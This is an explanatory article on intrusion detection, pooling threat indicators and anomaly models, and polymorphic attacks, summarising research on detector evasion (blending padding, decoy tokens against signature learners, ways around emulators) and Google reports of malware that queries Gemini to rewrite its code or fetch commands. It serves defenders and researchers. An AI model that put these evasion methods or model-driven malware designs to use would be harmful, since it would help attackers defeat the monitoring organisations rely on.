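# Sharing threat indicators and anomaly models between organisations, and resistance to polymorphic attacks

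## How attacks are detected, and why one organisation sees too little

Many organisations that monitor their computer networks for signs of attack share some of what they find with others who may face the same attackers. They share anything from a single suspicious web address to a trained statistical model of how a network normally behaves, through industry bodies, commercial vendors, public agencies and informal mailing lists. They usually want to keep the underlying traffic and logs private, because these contain personal data, business secrets and much information about how their defences work.

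The watching itself goes by the name of intrusion detection. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, define it as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. They wrote the guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and although it is old it has no successor: NIST released a draft revision in 2012, never finished it and later retired it. Its basic division is still in use. A defender can look for known signs of attack, or can learn what is normal and look for departures from it. (The guide adds a third method, which checks traffic against a vendor's rules for how each communication protocol should work. Those rules are universal, so members have little of their own to pool.)

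### Matching known signs

Signature detection compares each event with a list of patterns that correspond to known threats. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", both characteristic of one piece of malware (malicious software). The method is simple because it only matches strings, but an attacker can evade this pattern by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". The method also keeps no memory of earlier events, so it misses an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps if no single step matches a listed pattern.

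Someone must see an attack before anyone can write a signature for it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reviews a large test of signature detectors that Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors.

Most signatures are built from threat indicators, which are observable signs of an attack that one organisation can pass to another. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) lists typical indicators, including the network address of a server from which an attacker controls infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email and the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it works as a fingerprint because changing one character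 of the file changes the hash. The guide puts descriptions of how attackers behave in a separate category, but organisations exchange those too, and they are also threat indicators in the wider sense of the term. Defenders rely heavily on indicators. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes defenders using them to identify, trace and block malicious activity in networks and on individual machines.

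### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection can detect attacks the defender has not seen before. The defender records a site's activity over a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks, and uses it to build a profile of normal behaviour. This learned profile, called an anomaly model, is used to flag activity that departs from normal. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a network where web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the internet border during working hours. When the share rises well above that, the system alerts an administrator. Similar profiles can cover the emails a user sends, the failed logins on a machine or the load on a processor.

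Anomaly detection can catch new malware that has no signature, because the malware may still send thousands of emails or open thousands of connections. But plenty of harmless activity is also unusual. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month, which will look like an attack if the training period missed it. Analysts also find it hard to work out why an anomaly model raised an alarm, since the cause may be a combination of many events.

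A fixed profile becomes less accurate as the network changes. If the profile updates itself, an attacker can begin with very small amounts of malicious activity and increase them slowly enough that the profile absorbs each step as normal. The attacker may also have been inside the network during the training period, in which case the model treats the attack as normal from the start. A model can therefore be corrupt without anyone having tampered with it directly, which matters a good deal once other organisations rely on it.

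### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging an event tends to raise both rates, and a detector that flagged every event would score 100% on each.

A false-positive rate can look tiny and still ruin a detector. Take a network that produces one million events a day, 10 of them attacks, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. There are 999,990 harmless events, and a tenth of one percent of those is about 1,000. Even if the detector catches all 10 attacks, the analysts get some 1,010 alarms, of which about 1% are real. At five minutes an alarm, going through them takes 84 hours of work, every day. In general:

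share of alarms that are real = (attacks × detection rate) ÷ (attacks × detection rate + harmless events × false-positive rate)

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 7 | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.001% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

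Missing three attacks in ten barely changes the share of alarms that are real attacks (the last column), but cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold raises it from 1% to 50%. This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, harmless events outnumber them so heavily that even a small false-positive rate produces most of the alarms.

Axelsson worked through a similar case with one million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, the share would drop to around 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks, and that the anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-positive rates several orders of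 magnitude too high. Signature detectors came closer to an acceptable rate.

Axelsson assumed his figures for how often attacks occur, and the detectors are 25 years old. Field data since then suggest that his assumptions were, if anything, optimistic. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the network alerts reaching a working security operations centre, the team that reads an organisation's alarms. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite field data from one large environment in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, a hundred times lower than in the first row of the table. Other sites will differ, but Ndichu and colleagues count the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue. Tired analysts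 switch off whole classes of alarm or look only at those the tool has marked severe, and a skilled attacker can hide among the rest.

*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, surveyed 20 practitioners and studied another 21 in more depth. It found that most so-called false positives are "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly spots the behaviour it was built to spot, but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation. For example, a large transfer at three in the morning may be theft at one company and the nightly backup at another. Telling them apart takes local knowledge, which is hard to share along with an indicator or a model.

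### What one organisation misses

On its own, an organisation sees only the attacks that reach its network, and only once they arrive. An attack that is new to it may be months old elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer that shares nothing and relies on its own detection. Criminals steal millions of card numbers from it, and the breach goes unnoticed for several weeks. The card companies eventually find it because they can see fraud across many merchants and notice that the affected cards were all used at this one. The retailer keeps the details of the attack to itself, and over the following weeks the same methods work on several other retailers. A signature written after the first theft might have stopped some of those later attacks.

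Campaigns, in which one attacker goes after many targets, raise a different problem because each victim has only part of the evidence, such as a sender's address, a malware sample or a domain name in its logs. In another of Johnson and colleagues' scenarios, companies in one sector compare such evidence over a few years and notice that groups of incidents share malware and control domains. They conclude that what had looked like random attacks probably belong to a coordinated effort, a conclusion that no single company's logs would have supported.

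Measurements show large gaps in what any one organisation sees, even among firms whose business is to watch attackers. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) reports that Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators two leading commercial vendors held on 22 attacker groups and found marginal to no overlap. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) puts the overlap between two such vendors at 2.5 to 4.0%, and also measures the coverage of openly published sources. The best starting source, the US government's response team US-CERT, gave 27.8% coverage. Seven classes of source together reached 70.4%, and the published research of the large security vendors supplied the remaining 29.6 points.

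Files show the same pattern. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compared the feed of VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files from many submitters, with the records of a large security vendor. These are arguably the two biggest collections of their kind, yet they held largely different malicious files. In one comparison, VirusTotal had only 10.9% of the vendor's samples, probably because the number of malicious files is enormous and each firm encounters a small portion of them. However, the two collections may share more attacks than files, because a polymorphic attack changes its form at each use while keeping its effect, so it can leave a different file at every victim.

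Low overlap may mean that each organisation misses most of the attacks that could hit it, in which case pooling would help a lot. It may also mean that organisations face largely separate attackers, so that indicators from one would mostly describe attacks the others never face. Johnson and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that members of the same industry often run similar systems and hold similar data, so they tend to face attackers who use the same methods. Their argument implies that a sharing group's membership matters more than its size.

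Each additional source of threat intelligence also brings more false alarms to a team that, by the arithmetic above, already has too many. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* cites a finding that defenders use 7.7 threat intelligence providers on average, and describes the resulting volume of indicators as a source of overwhelming false positives.

### What members can share

Members can pool three kinds of thing, and each leaves something different at home.

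- Threat indicators. The member investigates an incident, extracts the signs that others could recognise, and sends those. The traffic, the logs and the story of the incident can stay behind. The package is often very small: one set that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre circulated about a group known as APT33 held nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names. A recipient can start matching at once, but only against attacks that somebody has already recognised.
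- Separately trained anomaly models. The member trains a model on its own activity and sends the finished model, while the records it learned from stay at home. The model may describe what the site usually sees, or what the site has set aside as suspicious. A recipient can run several of these side by side, each still bearing the marks of the place it came from.
- Updates to one joint model. Each member works out on its own data how a common model should change, and sends only that change. The data stay at home here too, but what comes back is one detector for everybody.

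The last of these is federated learning, in which members train a model together but keep their own data and send only changes to the model. A central server or the members themselves then combine the changes into one detector that all of them use. In *Balancing the trilemma*, Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez (2026) survey its use for detecting anomalies in power grids, factories and other systems where software controls physical equipment, and present it as a way to learn from many sites without gathering sensitive data in one place.

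Pinto and colleagues warn that even when members keep their training data and send only model parameters, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the private data from those parameters. They also warn that a malicious member can sabotage the common model by submitting corrupted changes. An organisation deciding whether to join therefore has to ask what it would gain over defending itself alone, what the others could learn about it, and who could corrupt the pool. It also has to consider whether pooling helps against attacks that keep changing. If an attack looks different at every victim, a hash from one victim does not help the next one detect it, and sharing is useful only if something else about the attack stays the same.

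## What changes and what stays fixed in a polymorphic attack

A polymorphic attack changes its form each time it is used but keeps the same effect, and each form is called a variant. Two variants may steal the same files even if they have no long sequence of bytes in common. Virus writers were using the technique by the early 1990s, and it later spread to network attacks and malicious scripts on web pages.

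Most of the careful research deals with shellcode, the machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw in how the program handles input. Shellcode is easy to experiment on because it is short and does a narrow job, but the results only partly apply to larger malware.

### How attackers disguise code

The classic method is to encrypt the body of the attack with a new random key each time, so that every variant looks like a different string of random bytes. A processor cannot run encrypted code, so the attack must also carry a short unencrypted routine, called the decoder, which decrypts the body on the victim's machine. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009), in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, put the typical decoder at 30 to 50 bytes, in shellcode of several hundred or several thousand bytes. If the decoder never changes, a defender can write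 a signature for it. The better tools, called polymorphic engines, therefore vary the decoder as well, for example by reordering its steps or adding instructions that do nothing. The decrypted body is the same in every variant, and it appears in memory once the decoder has run.

A metamorphic engine rewrites the whole program each time, using different instructions to do the same job, so the code has no fixed body and nothing needs decrypting. Metamorphic code is polymorphic under the broad definition above, but many papers use the word only for encrypted code. Metamorphic engines are harder to build, and Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos (2006), in *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation*, had not yet seen a purely metamorphic one for shellcode. They thought attackers preferred encryption partly for convenience, since many exploits fail if the code contains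 certain byte values, and an off-the-shelf encryption engine avoids those automatically.

Packing is a related technique for whole program files. A packer compresses or encrypts the file and attaches a routine that unpacks it at launch. Makers of legitimate software also pack their programs to shrink them or hinder copying, so packing is weak evidence of an attack. Packing alone does not make an attack polymorphic, because a packer with fixed settings can produce the same file every time.

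Encryption and rewriting make a variant unlike earlier variants, whereas blending makes it resemble the victim's normal traffic. The attacker studies what the site usually receives and adds padding until the attack has a similar mix of bytes. Song and colleagues combined two existing engines into one that did both, varying the decoder and blending the padding, and confirmed that the resulting shellcode still ran.

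### Which signs are cheap to change

Analysts often rank the signs of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change. The best-known ranking is the "Pyramid of Pain", which David Bianco proposed in 2013 and Paine and colleagues discuss in *Indicators of Compromise*. The table below adapts it to polymorphic attacks, starting with the signs that are easiest to change.

| Sign | What the attacker does to change it | What can still detect the attack |
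|---|---|---|
| File hash | Alters a single byte | Byte signatures, and everything further down |
| Byte pattern | Runs a polymorphic engine | Emulation, address and domain indicators, behaviour |
| Address or domain | Rents another server or registers another name | Signs of the tool, behaviour |
| Tool | Buys or writes another program | Descriptions of behaviour, anomaly models of activity |
| Behaviour | Finds another route to the same end | Normal models, if the new route is also unusual for the site |
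| Goal | Gives up what the attack was for | Nothing needs detecting |

An attacker does not have to work through these rows in order. A polymorphic engine changes the file but not the control server, so one shared domain name can expose thousands of variants until the attacker switches to another server. Switching is getting easier, though. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from the company's threat intelligence group, describes an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY whose operators can switch it to new control servers while it runs. The same edition reports that APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays, which can make an intrusion appear to come from home connections.

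The indicators that last longest are also the most likely to match harmless activity, whereas a file hash almost never matches a harmless file by accident. A sharing group that moves from hashes to behaviour gets indicators that still work when a new variant appears, but it also gets more false alarms.

An anomaly model's place in the table depends on what it learned from. A model of byte content belongs near the byte patterns, while a model of logins, connections and transfers belongs with behaviour. Detection also depends on whether the model describes normal or abnormal data. An abnormal model can recognise a new variant only if it resembles something the site has already set aside as suspicious, whereas for a normal model the variant needs only to look unusual for the site.

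### How much polymorphic engines vary

The decoder has to stay readable, so a defender might hope to detect every variant by modelling decoders. Song and colleagues tested this in the first version of their paper, from 2007, by asking how much of the space of all possible byte strings decoders fill and how far they overlap with harmless traffic.

They ran one piece of shellcode 10,000 times through each of six engines then in circulation and extracted the decoders. They treated a decoder of d bytes as a point in d-dimensional space, where each coordinate is the value of one byte, from 0 to 255. They then described each engine with two measures.

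- Variation strength is how widely the points scatter. It equals (1/d) × Σ√λ, where the λ are the d eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix. Each √λ is the spread of the points along one independent direction.
- Propagation strength is how far apart two variants from the same engine lie on average. For a pair x and y, the distance is ‖x − y‖ ÷ (‖x‖ + ‖y‖), taken at whichever rotation of y brings the two closest, so that shifting the same code along by a few bytes earns little credit. The average over all pairs is multiplied by 1 − η/d, where η is the number of bytes that stay fixed across the engine's output.

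The score is the product of the two divided by the same product for random bytes, so 1.00 means as varied as random bytes.

| Source of the strings | Variation strength | Propagation strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMmutate | 68.76 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| CLET | 53.00 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 53.24 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Jumpcall Additive | 44.62 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Fnstenv Mov | 15.70 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
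| Call4dWord | 14.62 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Random bytes | 73.74 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

ADMmutate's decoders were almost as scattered as noise, while the two weakest engines left large fixed blocks in every decoder. The score is only a rough guide to how hard an engine is to detect, since CLET came second even though all its decoders contained the same nine-byte string, which an ordinary signature could match. These fixed parts differed from engine to engine, and Song and colleagues found no feature that all six engines shared. A signature for one engine's decoders therefore does not match another's.

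Song and colleagues also looked beyond existing engines, using a genetic algorithm to search for ten-byte strings that act as self-modifying code. The algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates so far. Starting from about 45,000 known examples, it found roughly two million distinct strings in several weeks and showed no sign of slowing down. The byte values were spread almost evenly, and together the strings filled the space of three-byte combinations. They concluded that modelling this class of code with string signatures or certain kinds of statistical model is probably intractable.

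That conclusion rests on experiments, not a proof. Two million strings is a tiny sample of the 2^80 (about 10^24) possible ten-byte strings, and self-modifying code is a broader category than working decoders. Still, the result is a problem for any detector that looks for suspicious short byte sequences, because it would have to treat nearly all of them as suspicious.

### Modelling normal traffic instead

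Song and colleagues recommend modelling normal content, because a site's normal traffic is fairly regular and the defender has plenty of it, whereas the attacker decides what malicious traffic looks like. To limit the damage from false alarms, they suggest using a shadow honeypot, which Anagnostakis and colleagues proposed in 2005. An anomaly model sends unusual requests to a closely monitored copy of the server, which processes them and checks whether they are attacks. If the model flags a harmless request by mistake, the response is slower, but no analyst has to review the request.

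Experiments by Song and colleagues show that models of normal traffic are vulnerable too. One detector, PayL, compares the frequencies of single bytes with those in normal traffic. In a simulation, about 200 bytes of padding brought working shellcode close enough to the normal byte distribution to pass. Another detector, Anagram, stores every sequence of n bytes from its training traffic and flags a packet with too many new ones. The researchers recorded one day of requests to two university web servers and generated padding from them. Their first method stayed under Anagram's threshold for sequences of up to three bytes but failed at five. A second method, which reused whole pieces of the recorded requests, succeeded at five on both servers, but needed more padding than fits in one packet.

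The base-rate problem makes blending easier because it leads operators of busy networks to set loose thresholds, and the attacker only has to stay under them. But the attacker also needs a fairly accurate estimate of the traffic a particular site receives, since padding that suits one university's student pages may stand out at a bank. This difference between sites underlies the argument for many independent detectors. It also makes a site's model of normal traffic useful to an attacker.

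### Running the code to see what it does

Song and colleagues found two million strings without a common byte pattern by using a program that ran each candidate string in an emulator and checked whether the code modified bytes close to itself. Their evidence against modelling bytes therefore depended on detecting behaviour. They note that their detector resembled one that Polychronakis and colleagues had built to protect networks.

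That detector copies incoming traffic and tries to run each request as a program on a simulated processor, starting from each byte position in turn. Harmless data usually produces an illegal instruction early, which ends the run. A decoder keeps running, and two of its steps are hard to avoid. It must find its own location in memory, because the attacker cannot predict this reliably, and it must read the encrypted body to decrypt it. The detector raises an alarm when the code in a run finds its own location and then reads at least 19 different places in the request.

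Polychronakis and colleagues chose the threshold of 19 from measurements. With a small body of 128 bytes, the tested decoders made at least 32 such reads. In two million streams of random data (61 gigabytes), none that met the location test made more than six. In about 2.67 million streams of real client traffic, the highest count was five, even under a looser version of the test. Since none of those real streams caused a false alarm, the true false-positive rate is probably below about one in a million, a tenth of the best rate in the previous section's table. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the same traffic helped set the threshold.

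The emulator correctly decrypted 1,000 variants from each of ten engines, including ADMmutate, whose decoders look almost like noise on the measure used by Song and colleagues. The detector also caught every attack in a live test that combined three real exploits with these engines. These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues because engines can vary a decoder's bytes almost without limit, but the decoder must still decrypt the payload.

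Polychronakis and colleagues list several ways an attacker who knows about the emulator can evade it. The emulator misses code that does not decrypt itself, including purely metamorphic code, although later emulators cover some of this gap by looking for other operations that shellcode has to perform. It can lose track of code that relies on the contents of the victim's memory, which a network monitor cannot read. It stops after a set number of instructions, so a long loop placed before the decoder can keep it from reaching the decoder. It also cannot inspect encrypted connections unless it runs where the traffic has already been decrypted, such as on a proxy or the server itself. This last limit matters more today than in 2006, because most web traffic is now encrypted.

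Real attackers seem to have made little use of these options by 2009. *An Empirical Study of Real-world Polymorphic Code Injection Attacks* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2009) examined more than 1.2 million polymorphic attacks on production systems and found limited use of sophisticated obfuscation and extensive reuse of code between malware families. This reuse is encouraging for organisations that share threat information, because one victim's analysis can apply to many attacks. But the researchers collected their sample with network-level emulation, so it would be missing any attacks that evaded the emulator.

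### Learning signatures from examples the attacker wrote

Pooling samples can help defenders find the parts of a polymorphic attack that stay fixed. A victim with only one variant cannot tell which parts of it will recur, but ten members with a variant each can compare them and keep what the variants have in common. Several systems automated this in the mid-2000s, including Polygraph, by James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song, and a successor called Hamsa. They look for tokens, short strings that recur across samples of an attack, and combine them into a signature. Polychronakis and colleagues point out that such systems need several samples to produce a signature, which makes them useless against an attack aimed at a single target.

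Systems that learn signatures from attack samples have a deeper weakness, because the attacker writes the samples. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker can add tokens that do nothing, so that the learner wrongly treats them as essential parts of the attack. This works even when every sample is correctly labelled as an attack. Their targets included their own system, Polygraph.

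Suppose there are 1,000 possible decoys and each variant includes each one independently with a probability of 80%. About 107 decoys will appear in all of ten samples by chance (1,000 × 0.8^10). A learner that requires every shared token will put them all into the signature. The next variant will almost certainly lack at least one of them, so the signature will miss it.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, turned such attacks into a general lower bound on mistakes. The bound applies under these assumptions:

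- The signature depends on which tokens appear in the content of an attack.
- The attacker knows how the learner works and can choose the samples it sees.
- For each essential token, the attacker can find decoys that look equally plausible, which means that they are about as rare in harmless traffic. Call the number of candidates r, counting the real one.
- After each mistake, the learner finds out the right answer. This favours the defender.

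The proof uses a halving argument. The learner receives a sample that contains half of the remaining candidates for an essential token and must decide whether it is an attack. If it classifies the sample as an attack, the essential token may be in the other half, and the alarm is false. If it classifies the sample as harmless, the token may be in this half, and the learner has missed an attack. Either mistake rules out only half the candidates. So for any fixed learning rule, some choice of essential token causes at least log₂ r mistakes, where r is the number of candidates per token, or n × log₂ r for a signature with n essential tokens. With 1,024 candidates for each of three tokens, that is at least 30 mistakes. Choosing at random can at best halve the expected number.

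The figure of thirty mistakes applies to a learner that risks false alarms in order to learn quickly. The base-rate problem gives defenders reason to avoid that risk. A learner that allows no risk of false alarms must require every token shared by all samples so far, so the attacker can evade each new signature by dropping one more decoy. With 1,024 candidates for a single token, up to 1,023 successive signatures can fail. Each failure may affect many victims, because the attacker can keep using a variant until the corrected signature reaches everyone. Faster sharing shortens that interval but does not change the number of failures.

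The bound weakens if plausible decoys are scarce, or if the signature uses features that the attacker cannot plant, such as the flaw that the attack exploits. Song and colleagues describe research on vulnerability signatures, which cover all inputs that trigger a given flaw instead of one exploit. Every variant has to trigger the flaw, so a signature that one member writes can protect all members who run the same software. But someone has to understand the flaw first, which is hard to do from attack samples alone. A vulnerability signature also doesn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

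### Malware rewritten by language models

Metamorphic code was rare because it is hard to build an engine that rewrites a whole program without breaking it. A language model can attempt the rewrite on request. Reports from Google's threat intelligence group describe in some detail how far attackers have taken this, and they distinguish experiments from use in real operations.

The clearest example of self-rewriting malware is PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025 and described that November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). It is a small program that installs other software, designed to request new versions of its code from Gemini that antivirus software would not recognise. One version prompted the model to rewrite the entire source code every hour. Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental. In some samples the developer had disabled the function that replaces the old code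 with the new, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

Each hourly rewrite of PROMPTFLUX had to keep the key for Gemini's programming interface, the decoy installer and the instructions for the next rewrite. The malware also had to contact the model and save itself where Windows would start it again. A defender can look for these signs however the code changes, although plenty of legitimate software contacts language models too. Because PROMPTFLUX depended on Gemini, Google was also able to intervene, and it disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the malware.

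APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in what Google called its first observation of malware querying a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL queries a model for commands that gather system information and copy documents, then runs whatever comes back, but it does not rewrite itself. The commands may vary from one use to the next while their purpose stays the same, so this variation falls between the byte patterns and the behaviour in the table above.

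Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) added HONESTCUE, malware that requests the source code of its second stage from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory. The second stage leaves no file on disk to hash. Google judged that HONESTCUE was the work of one person or a small group and was probably still a proof of concept. Google had not seen any government-backed group achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

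The May 2026 edition covers two programs that attackers did use, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in intrusions against Ukrainian organisations. Google links these intrusions to Russia. While preparing the malware, the attackers used a language model to write large amounts of harmless filler that hides the malicious part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. The code does not change itself at each victim. The filler can also make the malware easier to detect, much as the nine-byte string did for CLET, and comments in CANFAIL's source mark which blocks are never used.

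By that point, attackers were using models in real operations to write disguises in advance and to supply commands during attacks, while the malware that used a model to rewrite its whole body was still an experiment. Google's later reports concentrate on automation. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarises the September edition as showing that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Such agents could make it easier to vary an attack's behaviour as well as its code. If they choose their methods afresh for each victim, shared descriptions of behaviour will go out of date sooner.

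## Exchanging threat indicators, and guarding against false ones

A polymorphic attack may leave a different file at every victim, but its variants often contact the same control server. If one victim finds that server in its logs and shares the record, other organisations can add a rule that blocks it. The record has to be correct, because false entries can be shared just as easily.

### From one victim to another member's firewall

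*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical intrusion, which begins when an employee opens an emailed PDF. A script in the PDF downloads malware, which contacts a control server and scans the internal network for vulnerable machines. Suppose this happens at a hospital, and the control server has the address 203.0.113.7. The hospital's tools record the file, the connection and the scanning. But the records also contain internal addresses, machine names and perhaps details of staff or patients, so the hospital cannot share them as they are.

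An analyst has to pick out the attacker's address from the many harmless ones in the records, describe the attacker's behaviour in standard terms, remove anything that identifies the hospital, and convert the result into a format that other members' software can read. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 people who do this work at five organisations and found that they still do most of it by hand. Seventeen named the exposure of sensitive information as a challenge, and 13 named separating malicious indicators from noisy data.

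The same researchers tested three recent language models on these steps, using evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed campaigns. The models separated malicious from harmless indicators better than fixed rules did. When the prompt put privacy first, they also found nearly all the planted identifying details. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators, and when removing identifying details they had trouble telling the attacker's servers from the victim's. If a model deletes the attacker's address, 203.0.113.7, because it seems to belong to the hospital, the other members won't know to block it.

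The usual format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), in which each indicator is a short text record with named fields. A slightly simplified example:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| pattern | ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7' | What to look for in traffic or logs |
| valid_from | 1 December 2026 | Start of the period in which a match counts |
| valid_until | 31 December 2026 | End of that period |
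| confidence | 80 | How sure the sender is, from 0 to 100 |
| created_by_ref | Identifier of the sender | Who vouches for the indicator |
| object_marking_refs | "Amber" | How far recipients may pass it on |
| revoked | false | Changes to true if the sender withdraws the indicator |

The end date and the confidence are optional, so some indicators arrive without either.

The hospital sends the record to its Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (ISAC), a body through which organisations in one sector exchange threat information. The ISAC can remove the hospital's name and publish the indicator under its own. Members can then collect it through TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a protocol for requesting STIX records over an encrypted web connection. Each member's software periodically queries the ISAC's server for everything new since its last query.

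Many groups use MISP, an open-source sharing platform. Each organisation can run its own copy, and these copies exchange entries. Whoever adds an entry decides how widely it may be shared and marks whether it is reliable enough for automatic detection. APNIC's *Cooperating and defending against COVID-19 scammers* (2020) describes how MISP can turn feeds (regularly updated lists of indicators) into rules for Snort, an intrusion detection program.

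At a second hospital, software receives the indicator, checks the address against a list of services it must never block, and applies the hospital's own policy. That policy might be to block addresses with a confidence of 75 or more, raise an alert for those between 40 and 75, and store the rest for investigations. In this case the software adds a rule that blocks outgoing connections to 203.0.113.7. It also searches old logs, since a connection from last week could mean that the attacker is already inside. If it finds one, the hospital can report a sighting so other members know the server is still in use.

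The rule should expire, because hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another. Feeds vary widely in how long they keep an address. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) found that one feed kept addresses for 90 days and another for 30, while a list of botnet control servers kept over 99% of its entries for the whole study, nearly eight months. Some feeds give no end date and let the recipient decide when to remove an address.

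MISP can also lower an entry's score gradually:

score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the entry's lifetime and δ sets how quickly the score falls. With a base score of 80 and a lifetime of 30 days, an entry last sighted 15 days ago scores 40 if δ is 1. If δ is 0.3, it still scores 72 and loses most of that in the last few days. A new sighting resets t to zero. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a working system that marks old entries as inactive instead of deleting them, so an analyst searching old logs can still see that an address was once listed.

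### Speed and the choice of partners

How quickly organisations must exchange and check indicators depends on how soon an attacker reaches the next victim. Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, measured this with logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems in the US and Europe. About 20% of the addresses that set off alerts did so at more than one network, and these addresses caused over 40% of all alerts. More than 75% of the time, such an address reached the next network within ten minutes of the previous one.

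On average, each system had more than 10% of its attacks in common with only four to six others, and these groups barely changed over a month. Networks that raised similar kinds of alert were more likely to share attackers, which suggests that attackers chose them because they ran similar software. Having neighbouring addresses did not make networks more likely to share attackers. Where the logs recorded the type of attack, nearly every group had one dominant type, such as attacks on mail servers.

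Katti and colleagues then simulated several ways of choosing partners. Each system blocked an address after 1,000 suspicious packets in a day. After 50 packets, it queried its partners for their counts and blocked the address if the combined total passed 1,000. They used the first half of a month's logs to find groups of partners and the second half to test them.

| Partners | Reduction in alerts to review | Shared attackers missed | Queries per system per minute |
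|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 39% | 0 |
| A few, chosen at random | 38% | 37% | about 1.3 |
| The system's own group | 73% | 5% | about 1.3 |
| All 1,700 systems | 81% | 0% | 455 |

The third column counts attackers that a system failed to block but would have blocked with help from the entire pool. Randomly chosen partners were barely better than none, but a few well-chosen partners helped almost as much as the entire pool, with a small fraction of the traffic. A member can also check the reputation of five partners and sign contracts with them, which is hardly possible with 1,700.

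Organisations need to disclose little to find the right partners. A trusted third party can work out the groups from the time, source address and packet count of each attack, without learning what the attack was or which machine it hit. An ISAC groups its members by sector, which may be a reasonable substitute if firms in a sector run similar software. Katti and colleagues could not test this because they did not know what business most of the networks were in.

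The ten-minute figure means that a daily list arrives too late for most shared attackers, and so does an hourly TAXII request or an entry that waits for an analyst's approval. However, the data are more than 20 years old, and Katti and colleagues themselves warned that the pattern might not last. Attackers can now rent cloud servers for an hour or route traffic through thousands of home connections, which makes source addresses less stable. The study also covered mainly noisy attacks that set off many alerts. An intruder who spends weeks inside one company before moving to the next leaves much more time for sharing. (Alerts from anomaly models are harder to pool in this way, because each depends on what is normal at its own site.)

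### What feeds cover and how late they arrive

Most organisations get their indicators from feeds rather than from a few close partners. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, collected between December 2017 and July 2018. Among addresses that scanned the internet for weak machines, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that tried to guess passwords, and over 97% for malware, botnets, spam and exploits. Data from two years earlier showed much the same pattern.

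Low overlap alone does not show that feeds miss much, so Li and colleagues also compared the scan feeds with data from a network telescope, a large block of mostly unused addresses where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and the scan feeds together listed 1.7% of them. They listed around 10% of the addresses that scanned more than 10,000 targets in a day. The feeds therefore missed most scanners, though many of those were small and probably did little harm.

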